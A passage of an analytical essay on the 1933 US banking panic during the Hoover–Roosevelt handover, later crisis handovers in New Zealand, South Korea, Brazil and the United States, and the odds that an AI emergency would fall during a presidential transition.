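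Temin and Wigmore (1988), in *The End of One Big Deflation*, list seasonally adjusted monthly growth rates for industry in 1933. The last column below shows cumulative growth, calculated from their figures for all industry, starting from January.

| Month in 1933 | Cars (% change) | Steel (% change) | All industrial production (% change) | All industrial production (January = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
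| January | −2 | 7 | 0 | 100 |
| February | −29 | 0 | −2 | 98 |
| March | −20 | −26 | −5 | 93 |
| April | 42 | 46 | 7 | 100 |
| May | 18 | 35 | 16 | 116 |
| June | 19 | 35 | 14 | 132 |
| July | 14 | 29 | 10 | 145 |
| August | 6 | −20 | −5 | 138 |

If output would have stayed at January's level without the panic, industry lost 2 per cent of a month's production in February, 7 per cent in March and almost nothing in April. The total is 9 per cent of a month's production, or about three days' worth. Car production fell most in February, when Detroit's banks closed. These figures leave out farms, shops and services, where bank closures may have done more harm.

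Hoover would have objected that output was not flat before the panic, because a recovery was under way until the election. The evidence partly supports him. American production of investment goods, such as machinery, rose 17 per cent from the third quarter of 1932 to the fourth, and fell only 3 per cent in the first quarter of 1933. But the election came in the middle of the fourth quarter, so these figures cannot show whether growth stopped on 8 November. Other measures were weaker. New orders for plant equipment stopped falling early in 1932 but did not begin a sustained rise for another year, and consumer spending on everyday goods reached its low point in December.

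Hoover was right that the long decline had stopped. But the recovery was feeble, and it seems to have stalled after the election and reversed only when the banks began to close. If industry would otherwise have grown by 1 per cent a month from January, it lost about five days' production to the panic rather than three.

The effect on employment is harder to isolate, because there was no official monthly count of the unemployed. The usual estimates of unemployment are about 24 per cent of the labour force in 1932 and 25 per cent in 1933. The closures certainly put people out of work, but most of those without jobs in March 1933 had already been out of work before the election or would have been out of work whoever was president.

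### What the crisis did for later policy

The panic may have contributed a good deal to some later policies. Congress gave Roosevelt control over gold and foreign exchange within a week of his inauguration. Wigmore argues that these controls did more to keep the banks stable than any domestic measure, because they stopped large depositors from turning dollars into gold. They also let Roosevelt lower the dollar's value in small steps between April and July without causing another run.

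Federal deposit insurance may be another gain from the delay, if the delay made the panic worse and the worse panic made insurance possible. Congress approved it in June 1933, although Roosevelt opposed it, and it began in January 1934 with a limit of $2,500. From 1934 to 1940 an average of only 45 banks a year suspended payments. Wigmore thinks Congress acted because the closures had frightened so many people with modest savings. But thousands of banks had failed before that winter, and Congress might well have passed insurance anyway.

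The two administrations lost the chance to prepare together for the World Economic Conference, but this probably mattered less than Hoover thought. When the conference met in June, Roosevelt refused to stabilize the dollar, and earlier work by jointly chosen delegates would not have resolved that disagreement.

### If the banks had closed sooner

Hoover could have closed every bank on 15 February, the day after Michigan's holiday began. If the banks had obeyed, the order had also stopped gold payments, and Congress had quickly passed a law to reopen the sound banks, the closure would have prevented most of the $1.7 billion rise in currency that Silber's figures show over the next three weeks. It would also have saved the New York Fed the $330 million in gold it lost in the first days of March, and part of what it lost in February. It would not have made Detroit's banks solvent, and business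 would still have suffered from a closure, but three weeks earlier.

This case depends heavily on Congress. If the lame-duck session had refused to pass emergency banking laws, the banks might have stayed shut until Roosevelt's Congress acted, and reopened no sooner than they did, on 13 March. That would have meant twenty-six days without normal banking. In fact, banks were closed across the country for about ten days in March, when industrial output fell by 5 per cent. If the damage grew in proportion to the length of the closure, industry would have lost about 13 per cent of a month's output in twenty-six days, against an actual loss of 9 per cent. Officials could have reduced the harm by letting closed banks do essential business, but an early closure with no plan to end it could easily have been worse than waiting.

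A joint order on the night of 2 March was more practical but would have prevented less damage. If Roosevelt had accepted Mills's terms and Congress had passed the law by Tuesday 7 March, the New York Fed would have kept the gold and currency that it paid out on Friday, and the banks might have reopened about three days sooner. On the same scale as before, three days of closure reduced industrial output by about half a day's production. All the money hoarded in February would still have been out of the banks, and the examiners would still have had thousands of doubtful banks to sort.

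By Friday night, a national order closing the banks would have saved little, because most states closed their banks on Saturday morning anyway. A national order would have been more orderly, but the gold withdrawn on Friday would already have gone.

An inauguration on 20 January would have changed more. Roosevelt would have been president for twenty-five days when Michigan closed its banks, and a friendly Congress would have been in office since 3 January. He would still have needed to choose a Treasury secretary earlier, trust Hoover's officials and get a plan for emergency currency, which nobody had yet devised. The officials devised one in a day once they had to, so he could probably have closed and reopened the nation's banks before the end of February.

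It is less certain that Roosevelt would have acted so boldly. Without a nationwide panic, he might have tried to rescue Michigan on its own, and Congress might have asked more questions about the banking bill. Investors who feared devaluation would also have had reason to buy gold in early January. But Roosevelt could have stopped gold payments as soon as he took office, and neither Hoover nor the states could have acted as quickly with the votes in Congress to support them.

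The economic recovery might also have begun earlier. Suppose that everything Roosevelt did in 1933, and all its effects, had come six weeks sooner. The country would have had six fewer weeks at the industrial output of early 1933 and six more at that of December, which was about 20 per cent higher. The gain would have been about nine days' production. This estimate allows for the autumn slump, which would also have come earlier. But the earlier start would not have helped banks that failed before 20 January.

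### What Hoover's terms would have prevented

If Roosevelt had made and kept the promises Hoover wanted on the currency and the budget, he could not have taken the country off gold on 19 April, when he stopped most gold exports and said he wanted prices to rise. Industrial production rose by more than half between March and July, and a good deal of research attributes much of the increase to his change of policy.

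The basic argument concerns the real cost of borrowing:

real interest rate = stated interest rate − expected inflation.

A firm that borrows at 3 per cent and expects prices to fall by 10 per cent faces a real interest rate of 13 per cent, because it will repay the loan in dollars worth more than those it borrowed. If it comes to expect prices to rise by 5 per cent, the real rate is −2 per cent even if the stated rate is still 3 per cent, and the firm has a reason to buy machinery now.

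Temin and Wigmore took their framework from the economist Thomas Sargent, who had studied how several European countries ended runaway inflation in the 1920s. Sargent argued that isolated measures do little unless people believe the government is following new rules and won't return to its old habits. Temin and Wigmore thought leaving gold worked the same way against deflation, by ending the expectation that prices would keep falling. The United States held a third of the world's gold and exported more than it imported, so everyone could see that Roosevelt had chosen to devalue in April and that markets had not forced him to.

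Their evidence is mostly about timing. Investment spending jumped in the second quarter of 1933, before consumers' everyday spending had moved much, as one would expect if people's expectations about the future had changed. In the third quarter, American production of investment goods was 158 per cent higher than a year earlier, compared with rises of between 13 and 43 per cent in six European countries. When Roosevelt briefly ordered the Federal Reserve to support the dollar in July, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading shares, fell from 108 to 88 in four days.

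They also traced a more direct route through farms. The price of cotton rose as the dollar fell, farmers spent some of the money on cars, and carmakers bought steel. Across the states, a dollar of farm income was associated with about four times as many car sales as a dollar of other income. The American Economic Association's *As farmers go, so goes the nation* (2019) summarizes a later, more detailed study of this route by Joshua Hausman, Paul Rhode and Johannes Wieland. Crop prices rose by about 10 per cent between 18 and 20 April, while prices of livestock and other farm goods that were not traded abroad barely changed. The price of cotton in England, in pounds, did not change significantly, so the rise in crop prices was almost certainly caused by the fall in the dollar and not by a sudden shortage of crops.

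Income from crops nearly tripled between March and July. Car sales grew most in the states and counties that depended on crops, and less in places such as Wisconsin, where farmers mostly sold milk. Farmers were deep in debt and likely to spend extra money, whereas many of the people who lost from devaluation would have saved it. On that basis, Hausman and his colleagues estimated that farm recovery explains 20 to 60 per cent of the growth that spring. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how much more of each extra dollar farmers spent than other people did.

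Nobody surveyed Americans about inflation in 1933, so Jalil and Rua (2015), in *Inflation Expectations and Recovery from the Depression in 1933*, looked for evidence of expectations in newspapers and business forecasts. Articles mentioning inflation in five large newspapers rose from 340 in March to 1,247 in April, and by the end of May all five business forecasters they examined were predicting higher prices. They also identified five days between April and June with surprising news that contemporaries thought inflationary, beginning with the departure from gold. On average, share prices rose by about 5 per cent within a day of such news and the dollar fell by about 2 per cent.

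Jalil and Rua estimated the effect on output using a statistical model that predicts industrial growth from the money supply and from bank and business failures. Between April and July, output grew about 7 percentage points a month faster than the model predicted. Over the four months, this excess accounts for 88 per cent of the rise in production since March. When they used unexpected changes in prices instead of the money supply, the share fell to 48 per cent.

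The two economists recognize that both figures include the effects of anything else unusual about those four months. They argue that no other policy fits as well, and that cheaper exports cannot be the explanation because trade was a small part of the American economy. They also compare the United States with other countries in the four months after each left gold. By League of Nations figures, industrial production rose by 69.5 per cent in the United States and fell by an average of 2.6 per cent in the others. This suggests that the exchange rate was not the only cause of the American rise. But it also means that leaving gold did not normally produce a boom, so some of America's growth may have come from its banks reopening.

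The expectations are also somewhat uncertain. Jalil and Rua list four earlier statistical estimates of expected inflation in mid-1933. Two imply that people expected inflation of 6 and 12 per cent a year, but the other two imply that they still expected prices to fall by more than 10 per cent. Such methods project past trends forward, so they may well miss a sudden change of policy. Newspapers and forecasters are better evidence, though they don't show how much inflation people expected.

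Gauti Eggertsson (2008) combined the change on gold with Roosevelt's other policies in a mathematical model of the whole economy. According to Jalil and Rua, he concluded that the new regime explains 79 per cent of the recovery in output between 1933 and 1937. In his account, Roosevelt broke three dogmas that had bound Hoover: the gold standard, a balanced budget and small government. *Great Apprehensions, Prolonged Depression*, a critique published in Econ Journal Watch, rejects this contrast.

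The contrast is certainly too simple on spending. Hoover created the RFC, and one of Roosevelt's first acts was to ask Congress for $500 million in cuts to veterans' benefits and federal pay. Still, federal spending rose by about $2 billion in the year to June 1934, and revenue rose by only half as much. A pledge to balance the budget would have ruled out most of the difference. But most of the New Deal's programmes took effect in 1934 or later, as Temin and Wigmore point out. The promise on gold would therefore have done more damage in 1933 than the promise on the budget.

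Evidence from other countries broadly supports this view of gold. Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke (2023), in *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions*, used 778 monthly and quarterly data series to reconstruct the inflation forecasts that a modern central bank would have made at the time. Expected inflation rose and real interest rates fell after countries left gold, and several statistical methods supported the conclusion that leaving gold caused these changes. Production, however, rebounded strongly in many countries, above all the United States, but kept falling in several others, according to the American Economic Association's *Recovering from economic depressions* (2024).

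### Did reopening the banks start the recovery?

The New York Stock Exchange reopened on 15 March, after closing along with the banks. The Dow rose 15.34 per cent that day, its largest one-day rise on record. Roosevelt did not take the country off gold for another five weeks. Silber concludes from this timing that the bank holiday itself had changed what people expected.

Shares had not traded for almost two weeks, so he checked whether the rise was merely eight trading days of ordinary movement arriving at once. Since the election, the Dow's typical daily movement had been 2.48 per cent. Over eight days the typical movement grows with the square root of the number of days, to about 7 per cent. The rise, which is 14.27 per cent when expressed as a continuously compounded return, was 2.03 times as large:

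14.27 ÷ (2.48 × √8) ≈ 2.03.

That is only just statistically significant by the usual test, but three other share indexes gave stronger results. Temin and Wigmore had dismissed the holiday as bad news about the economy and written that markets were quiet in the first month, which is clearly wrong for 15 March.

Silber thinks investors were responding to the government's implied guarantee of deposits. The Reserve Banks had feared losing money on loans to weak banks, but on 11 March Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover such losses. Mills, who had left office a week earlier, read the promise to the New York Fed's directors. That day the *New York Times* reported in a headline that officials saw a deposit guarantee in the new law. Most depositors did not read the *Times* and did not know about the promise to the Reserve Banks, but bankers and large investors had reason to believe that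 the government would not let reopened banks run out of cash.

Roosevelt's cuts to federal pay and benefits may also have helped the market, and the *Chicago Tribune* gave them part of the credit. Investors were partly welcoming a move towards the balanced budget that Hoover had wanted.

Silber's explanation and the research on gold are more compatible than either side suggests. Industrial output returned to January's level in April, and most of that month had passed before Roosevelt gave up gold. Reopening the banks can explain that recovery. But by July output was 45 per cent higher than in January, when most banks had also been open. Something else must explain the further rise, and the change of policy is the best candidate.

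### Which would have been worse?

Between May and December 1933, industry produced a little over two months' more output than it would have at January's rate. If a promise to stay on gold had prevented 20 per cent of this gain, the bottom of Hausman and his colleagues' range, industry would have lost about thirteen days' production. At the 88 per cent in Jalil and Rua's main estimate, it would have lost about fifty-seven. The panic reduced output by three to five days' production, and the whole six-week difference between the old inauguration calendar and the new one reduced it by perhaps nine.

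These sums are rough. They apply estimates for the spring to the whole year, and some of the spring boom was probably firms stocking up before prices rose. The economy might also have recovered in another way. But the estimates would have to be badly wrong to change which cost was larger, since even the lowest figure for keeping the promise Hoover wanted exceeds the highest for the delay. Keeping the promise would not have been much better for the banks, either. Many rural banks were in trouble because farmers could not repay their loans. Higher crop prices helped farmers to pay, and *Business Week* wrote that spring that "70-cent wheat makes a lot of sick banks well again".

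Roosevelt could have made the promise and broken it in April. The economic cost would have been smaller, but he would have gone back on his word about people's money a month after asking them, in his radio address of 12 March, to trust him with their savings.

A narrow deal to close the banks could have avoided both the damage from delay and the concessions that a broader agreement would have required. Hoover would have had to issue an order covering gold as well as deposits, and Roosevelt to promise support for emergency laws, but they would not have had to agree on the dollar's future value or the budget. Such a deal was nearly on offer by 2 March, but most of the damage had already been done. It would have helped much more in mid-February, when Roosevelt's support might have won over the House Democrats, whose backing was what an early closure most lacked. Mills asked Woodin that month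 about an order to limit withdrawals, but Hoover was also asking Roosevelt to give up most of his programme.

Hoover had his own reasons to dislike the narrow version. An order stopping gold payments would have suspended the gold standard while he was still president. It would also have made it easier for Roosevelt to devalue, by keeping gold in the country and speculators out of the market until 4 March.

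## How have later governments handled a crisis during a handover?

New Zealand had a similar crisis over three days in July 1984. Money was leaving the country, and the defeated prime minister wanted his successor to join him in ruling out a devaluation. The successor refused, as Roosevelt had, but unlike Hoover, the outgoing leader gave way. South Korea, Brazil and the United States have since made major financial decisions with a change of president approaching, each in a quite different way.

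### New Zealand, July 1984

In 1984 New Zealand had a fixed exchange rate, and its central bank, the Reserve Bank, sold foreign currency to dealers at the official price, much as the New York Fed had to hand over gold. On Thursday 14 June Sir Robert Muldoon, who was both prime minister and minister of finance, called an early election. Many dealers thought the opposition Labour Party would devalue if it won. The next day the Reserve Bank sold them $256 million of foreign currency and had only $240 million of liquid reserves left (Easton, 1989, *From Run to Float*).

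That weekend, officials advised Muldoon to devalue by 15 per cent. Instead he let the Reserve Bank sell foreign currency forward, which meant promising to deliver it later at a price fixed in advance. The drain on the reserves slowed, but dealers could now bet on a devaluation without putting up the money. By 15 July, the day after the election, these promises totalled NZ$1,222 million. Officials warned that the reserves would run out within seven days if money kept leaving at the previous week's rate.

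Muldoon's delay was expensive. When the New Zealand dollar lost 20 per cent of its value, foreign currency became 25 per cent dearer, so the Reserve Bank stood to lose roughly

NZ$1,222 million × 0.25 ≈ NZ$305 million

on the forward promises alone, before counting the premium it charged dealers. Croaking Cassandra's *Not on the brink of bankruptcy* (2024), a blog post by a former Reserve Bank economist, agrees that it would have been cheaper to devalue during the campaign. The post also suggests, with hindsight, that the currency may not have been overvalued at all. By July that hardly mattered, because nearly everyone except Muldoon expected a devaluation and acted accordingly.

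Labour won by a landslide, but its leader, David Lange, could not take office until officials had certified the results, at least ten days later. The Reserve Bank suspended currency dealing on the Sunday. Muldoon wanted a joint statement against devaluation, much as Hoover had wanted one from Roosevelt on his own policies, but Lange refused. On Monday evening Muldoon said on television that he would not devalue "so long as I am Minister of Finance". Lange replied in an interview, available as NZ On Screen's *Eyewitness News devaluation 1984*, that Muldoon's statement threatened more harm to the country's economy than any before it.

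Muldoon's deputy, Jim McLay, was watching. In *1984 And All That*, McLay (2012) recalled that three senior ministers came to his office within minutes, and that they decided Muldoon must either do what Lange wanted or go. They could not resign in protest, because Labour's new members could not yet replace them and Muldoon would have been left as the only minister. If Muldoon still refused, McLay would advise the governor-general, who formally appoints and dismisses prime ministers, to dismiss him and appoint McLay, who would carry out Labour's wishes for the few days that remained.

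At 8 a.m. on Tuesday McLay told Muldoon that under a "constitutional convention" a defeated government was only a caretaker and had to do what its successor asked. He cited Australia, where Malcolm Fraser's defeated government had devalued the year before at the request of the incoming Labor Party. McLay was not very confident in this precedent, and in 2012 he admitted that no such convention had existed in New Zealand at the time. Muldoon gave in after about fifteen minutes. He said that Lange's refusal to make a joint statement had made devaluation inevitable, which let him avoid conceding the constitutional point.

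McLay's account reflects well on him, but *Caretaker Government and the Evolution of Caretaker Conventions in New Zealand*, by the political scientists Boston, Levine and colleagues, also attributes Muldoon's change of mind to pressure from senior colleagues.

### How McLay's bluff became a rule

McLay issued a press statement that day setting out the convention he had just invented. A committee of officials repeated it in 1986 in nearly the same words, and both main parties accepted it at the next change of government, in 1990. It now appears in the Cabinet Manual, the official guide to running New Zealand's government, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC). Once it is clear who will govern next, the outgoing government should:

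- "undertake no new policy initiatives"; and
- act on the incoming government's advice on any matter too important to wait, even if it disagrees.

Ministers followed this rule as recently as November 2023, according to DPMC's *Arrangements for transition to a new administration* (2023).

Many other democracies have something like the first half of New Zealand's rule. Boston and colleagues cite a survey of fourteen parliamentary democracies in the mid-1990s, nearly all of which expected caretaker governments to avoid important decisions. Such restraint makes sense for appointments and long contracts, but it can do harm during a run on a bank or a currency, because money keeps leaving while ministers wait. The second half of New Zealand's rule avoids this delay by letting the successor decide and requiring the outgoing government to enact the decision.

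If the United States had followed such a convention in 1933, Hoover would probably have closed the banks on the night of 2 March. Roosevelt's suggestion that Hoover close them until noon on Saturday would have counted as advice, and Hoover could not have insisted on a promise about Congress in return. The convention would have achieved much less in February, when Roosevelt did not want Hoover to do anything in particular and declined to advise him, partly to avoid responsibility for the result.

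The convention would also have been harder to enforce in Washington. It is not a law, and it worked in 1984 because Muldoon's colleagues could have removed him within a day. No group of Republicans could have removed Hoover that quickly. McLay also knew the governor-general, Sir David Beattie, with whom he had worked as a lawyer, and Lange's deputy, Geoffrey Palmer, with whom he had debated constitutional questions. He could guess how each would react without asking.

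New Zealand has a separate procedure for when nobody knows who will govern next. Ministers should put off important decisions if they can, and otherwise make temporary arrangements that do not bind the next government. If neither is possible, they should consult other parties to find out whether most of the new parliament would support the decision. The Cabinet Manual lists emergencies among the matters that may need handling this way.

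The procedure was used for two months in 1996 while the parties formed a coalition. Boston and colleagues found that ministers interpreted it inconsistently. The education minister held up routine funding for universities and colleges while he consulted his opponents, although parliament had already voted most of the money. Ministers also left a worsening financial crisis at a Wellington health provider for the next government. No national emergency struck in those two months, so the procedure was not tested under those conditions.

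### South Korea and Brazil: promises before the vote

South Korea's crisis in 1997 was closer to a bank run. Korean banks had borrowed dollars abroad for short periods and lent them for longer ones, so they depended on foreign lenders to renew the loans. These lenders renewed 89 per cent of the seven largest commercial banks' short-term borrowing in July but only 59 per cent in November, according to the World Bank's *The Korean Financial Crisis of 1997*.

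With an election coming, the political parties tried to gain from the dispute over the carmaker Kia's future when it nearly went bankrupt in July. They cooperated more in December, after the government had turned to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. That month the IMF approved a credit of about $21.0 billion, with $5.6 billion available at once (IMF, 1997).

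The IMF also insisted that the leading presidential candidates endorse the policy programme attached to the loan. Michel Camdessus, its managing director, explained why on election day, 18 December, in the IMF's *Press Conference of Michel Camdessus, Managing Director* (1997). He said that whoever won, the programme would need the support of the whole country, particularly of those who might have governed it. The IMF released a second instalment the same day, bringing the total to $9 billion.

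Kim Dae-jung, an opposition leader whom earlier governments had imprisoned, won the election. At his first news conference he promised to "faithfully abide by" the outgoing government's agreements with the IMF, The Independent reported. Share prices still fell by 3 per cent. Neither his promise nor the candidates' endorsements had ended the run.

On 24 December the outgoing government announced faster reforms "in consultation with representatives of the President-elect" (IMF 1997, second statement). In return, the IMF planned to bring forward about $2 billion, and the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank would pay out $5 billion that week. Thirteen governments were prepared to release another $8 billion if foreign banks extended their existing loans.

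Kim Dae-jung had no legal authority until 25 February 1998, but he soon acted as though he did. His emergency economic committee was in close contact with Korea's foreign bankers by early January, and on 13 January he announced corporate reforms with the owners of the country's largest business groups. The outgoing president, Kim Young-sam, had an approval rating below 10 per cent and did not interfere. The Los Angeles Times' *Incoming Leader Calling Shots in S. Korea's 'Two-Headed Presidency'* reported that one government official did not know what the outgoing president was doing all day.

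Hoover had wanted an arrangement like this in December 1932, but Roosevelt feared that foreign governments would treat it as a commitment. In Korea, everyone involved wanted foreign banks to treat it as a commitment, because the banks were deciding whether to lend to a country that Kim would soon govern. South Korea avoided default but still had a severe recession in 1998.

Brazil's trouble in 2002 started well before the election. Investors took money out of the country because they feared that Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the left-wing Workers' Party candidate who was leading the polls, would abandon existing policies. In June he tried to reassure them with an open "Letter to the Brazilian people", promising to pay the country's debts and control inflation (BBC News, *Brazil's labour leader reassures investors*, 2002).

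The letter did not end the crisis, and in August the government of Fernando Henrique Cardoso agreed a new programme with the IMF. This time the Fund asked less of the candidates. According to Inter Press Service (2002), the finance minister, Pedro Malan, said it had not required any formal commitment from them and regarded their public statements as enough. The programme's main condition was that Brazil keep a budget surplus, before interest payments, of 3.75 per cent of its national income. Fox News' *IMF Approves $30B Brazil Bailout, Largest Ever* reported that Lula and his nearest rival said they would keep that target in 2003 but might lower it later.

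Cardoso met the candidates that month, but the two front-runners reserved judgement on the accord as they left, and the currency was still falling, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. In September the IMF (2002) reported that the programme and the candidates' support for its main elements had helped to improve market sentiment. The Fund was assessing the effect of its own loan, so VOA's less favourable report is a useful check. The assurances probably helped somewhat, but many investors evidently wanted to see what Lula would do in office.

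The credit was worth about $30.4 billion and ran until December 2003. Lula won the final round on 27 October 2002 and took office on 1 January 2003, so he was president for most of the credit's term. He then raised the surplus target to 4.25 per cent, and Brazil did not default.

Lula's budget promise was much easier to make than the ones Hoover wanted from Roosevelt. It concerned one figure for one year, and he was willing to keep it. Economists close to his party criticized the target, but he could accept it without giving up most of his programme.

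### The United States, 2008–09

Barack Obama won the US presidential election of 4 November 2008 during a banking crisis. He often said that the country had only one president at a time, which was roughly Roosevelt's argument too, but he applied it more flexibly than Roosevelt had.

In October 2008 Congress created a $700 billion fund, known as TARP, to rescue the financial system. George W. Bush's administration had committed the first half by January. The president could obtain the rest by notifying Congress, which then had fifteen days to block it. On 12 January 2009 Obama asked Bush to send the notice, saying it would be "irresponsible" to take office without "any potential ammunition" against a new emergency (Obama 2009, *Remarks by the President-Elect on Funds from the Troubled Asset Relief Program*). Bush sent it that day. His press secretary said he was acting on Obama's behalf (The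 Bond Buyer, *Bush Agrees to Ask Congress For Second Half of TARP Funds*).

Bush and Obama did not have to agree on how to spend the money. Obama's economic adviser, Lawrence Summers, was already promising Congress new help for homeowners and tighter controls on banks, according to The Washington Times (2009). Bush only had to sign the request, which he did eight days before Obama's inauguration on 20 January. Congress then had fifteen days, until 27 January, to block the money, and did not do so. If Obama had waited to sign the request himself, that period would have ended in early February.

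Bush had treated the carmakers differently a few weeks earlier. General Motors and Chrysler were running out of cash in December, and a rescue bill had failed in the Senate. Bush had at first refused to use the bank fund for them. He then lent them $17.4 billion from it, on tough conditions, according to a news report reposted by the property blog Real Estate Rochester MN (2009). The companies had until 31 March to show they could survive. The loans kept them open for three months and left Obama to decide whether to save them. Obama rejected their first plans, and both went through bankruptcy with more federal money.

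Bush's loans to the carmakers resemble the temporary arrangements that New Zealand's Cabinet Manual recommends, as does Roosevelt's proposal of 2 March 1933 to close the banks only until he took office. But Bush was lending money that Congress had already provided. Hoover had no law for reopening the banks, so a temporary closure looked riskier to him than a temporary loan did to Bush.

### What made the difference?

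| Handover | From election to taking office | Sums involved | Who held the power | What the successor was asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1932–33 | 8 November to 4 March (116 days) | New York Fed lost $584 million in gold from 1 February to 4 March | Hoover, under a doubtful law | Pledges on the currency, budget and borrowing, then a promise to call Congress | Roosevelt refused, and no national order came until he took office |
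| New Zealand, 1984 | 14 to 26 July (12 days) | NZ$1,222 million in forward promises | Muldoon | A joint statement against devaluation | Lange refused, and Muldoon let the devaluation go ahead |
| South Korea, 1997–98 | 18 December to 25 February (69 days) | $21.0 billion IMF credit | Kim Young-sam | Endorsement of the IMF programme before the vote | Kim Dae-jung endorsed it and helped to strengthen it |
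| Brazil, 2002–03 | 27 October to 1 January (66 days) | $30.4 billion IMF credit | Cardoso | Public support for the programme's main elements | Lula accepted the budget target for 2003 and kept to it |
| United States, 2008–09 | 4 November to 20 January (77 days) | $350 billion for banks, $17.4 billion for carmakers | Bush, though Congress could block the bank money | Nothing. Obama asked Bush to request the bank money | Bush requested it, and left the carmakers' future to Obama |

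Five cases are too few to prove much, especially as their economies and constitutions were so different. They do count against some simple explanations.

A short gap does not guarantee cooperation. New Zealand had the shortest by far and came closest to repeating 1933. The length of the gap matters mainly relative to how fast the crisis moves. New Zealand's officials expected the reserves to last seven days, but Lange could not take office for at least ten, so Muldoon could not have left the problem to him with the currency market open. The Reserve Bank could have kept the market shut in the meantime, with some harm to trade, but it could not have kept selling foreign currency at the old exchange rate. Hoover could just about leave the problem to Roosevelt, because on the evening of 3 March 1933 New York still had enough gold to last until Roosevelt took office the next day.

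The two sides also did not always need to agree on policy. Muldoon never accepted that Lange was right. Bush and Obama wanted different things from the bank fund but were both willing to have it available. Agreement mattered more in Korea and Brazil, because the programme was worth something to lenders only if the incoming president would carry it out.

An outside lender helped in both of those countries, partly because it asked the candidates to endorse its loan before the election. Before an election, any of the main candidates might win and inherit the crisis, so each has a reason to endorse the loan and gains little by refusing if the others endorse it. Hoover asked for pledges after Roosevelt had won, when Roosevelt had nothing to gain from sharing the blame. Hoover also had no money to offer him in return.

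No lender could have played the IMF's role in 1933, when the other large powers owed the United States money. The country may have been lucky, because a lender would probably have made staying on gold its main condition. Roosevelt would then have been unable to leave gold, the policy that did most for the recovery. The IMF's success in getting candidates to cooperate is therefore little evidence that its conditions were right.

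Trust between the leaders mattered less than one might expect, since Lange and Muldoon had almost none. But personal rivalry seems to have made a difference. Hoover and Muldoon, the two who resisted, had both just lost to the person they were dealing with. Kim Young-sam, Cardoso and Bush had not run because of term limits. It is presumably easier to cooperate with a successor who has not just defeated you. Australia is an exception, because Fraser devalued in 1983 for the party that had beaten him days before.

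The clearest contrast with 1933 is in who chose the policy. Lange and Obama each publicly asked for a specific decision, and the outgoing leader put it into effect. In February 1933, Hoover tried to choose the policy himself and have Roosevelt vouch for it. Korea and Brazil came closer to making that approach work, but they had help from an outside lender and relied on promises that the next president was prepared to keep.

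### The Presidential Transition Act

American law now gives a new president a good deal of help preparing for office, but almost no help making decisions jointly with the outgoing president. Apart from the Twentieth Amendment, which shortened the handover, the main reform is the Presidential Transition Act of 1963, which became law in 1964. It lets the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, give the incoming team offices and money for staff.

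Congress had passed seven bipartisan amendments to the Presidential Transition Act by 2024, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 118-313*. The most important change was to the timing of support. Until the 2008–09 handover, the incoming team received most of its help after the election. A 2010 amendment gave candidates support before the election, starting in 2012, and further changes took effect in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transition Act* (2016).

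On national security, the Act now has three main requirements, summarized by the Center for Presidential Transition (2024), which advises candidates and agencies:

- Investigators must work quickly on background checks, so that the president-elect's choices for senior security posts can have clearances before the inauguration.
- As soon as possible after the election, the president-elect must receive a classified summary of threats, covert military operations and pending decisions on the possible use of force.
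- A council in the White House must run emergency exercises involving several agencies.

A president-elect may learn of a pending decision to use force, but has no right to influence it. In an emergency, the sitting president does not have to consult the successor, who does not have to respond if asked. The bill that the Senate report recommended in 2024 also dealt with preparation, and would have required more regular meetings and earlier briefing papers.

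Preparation would have helped a little in 1933, perhaps by encouraging Roosevelt to choose a Treasury secretary sooner. But by the night of 2 March, officials on both sides had a workable proclamation and could reach each leader by telephone. They still lacked a decision, which the Transition Act would not have given them. The cooperation of January 2009 came before Congress amended the act in 2010 and 2016.

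### Two recent tests

The Act did not work smoothly in 2020. The main post-election help could not begin until the head of the GSA, Emily Murphy, formally identified the apparent winner. Donald Trump refused to concede the election of 3 November, and Murphy did not sign the necessary letter until 23 November. For almost three weeks, Joe Biden's team could not officially meet the people running the government's pandemic response.

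The practical damage is hard to measure. Presidential transitions have often begun informally months before the election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transition Act* (2020). Biden's advisers also included many former officials who knew the agencies well, and the first COVID-19 vaccinations outside trials began in the United States only in mid-December. But the next administration would have to run most of the vaccination campaign, and it had lost about a quarter of its time to prepare.

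In December 2022, Congress changed the law so that a single official can no longer hold up help for everyone by waiting for a concession. If two or more candidates have not conceded within five days of the election, the GSA must now support each of them until the result is clearer. This is why the budget proposal for the 2024 election mentions "multiple apparent successful candidates" (Hogue 2024, *Presidential Transition Act*).

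In 2024 the incoming president's team caused the delay. Trump won on 5 November, but his team did not sign an agreement with the White House on access to federal agencies until 26 November, or one with the Justice Department on background checks until 3 December. It never signed the GSA's agreement, and paid for the transition with private money. The Act did not require a president-elect to accept help. Investigators could not begin background checks until they received the names of the people to be checked.

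Trump could influence events before he had any formal powers. On 18 December 2024 he opposed a spending bill that leaders of both parties had negotiated to keep the government open, and the deal collapsed, much as the budget agreement of December 1932 had after Roosevelt rejected it. Congress passed a smaller bill a few days later, without the change to the federal debt limit that Trump wanted.

In January 2025 the Biden and Trump teams worked together on a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas in Gaza. Biden's envoy, Brett McGurk, and Trump's, Steve Witkoff, both took part in the talks in Qatar that led to an agreement on 15 January, five days before the inauguration. Both presidents wanted a ceasefire before Trump took office. Biden's team had the official role in the negotiations, while Witkoff could speak for the administration that would deal with the parties for the next four years. The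 Transition Act did not require this cooperation.

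## What would change if the emergency came from AI?

No American presidential transition has yet coincided with an AI emergency, meaning a fast-moving harm that AI systems cause or enable and that needs government decisions within hours or days. Little has been published on what would happen if one did. Most lawyers and analysts who wrote about emergency powers over AI in 2026 were responding to an order that a president's officials issued mid-term, and guides to presidential transitions cover emergencies in general. A comparison with 1933 must therefore use a hypothetical case, set under the laws and institutions of late 2026.

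### How likely is the coincidence?

The next scheduled change of president is on 20 January 2029, 74 days after the election of 7 November 2028. The present term has 1,461 days, so the chance that an emergency starting at a random moment in it would fall in the handover is

74 ÷ 1,461 ≈ 5 per cent.

Over the long run the chance is about half that, because only 12 of the 23 presidential elections from 1936 to 2024 led to a change of president. On these figures, anyone planning for AI emergencies should spend most of their time on the 95 per cent of the term that falls outside the transition.

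But emergencies take time to deal with. One that lasts 60 days will overlap the handover even if it starts up to 60 days before the election, which raises the chance to about 9 per cent. There may also be several emergencies. If ten start at random moments in the term, the chance that at least one starts in the handover is about 40 per cent.

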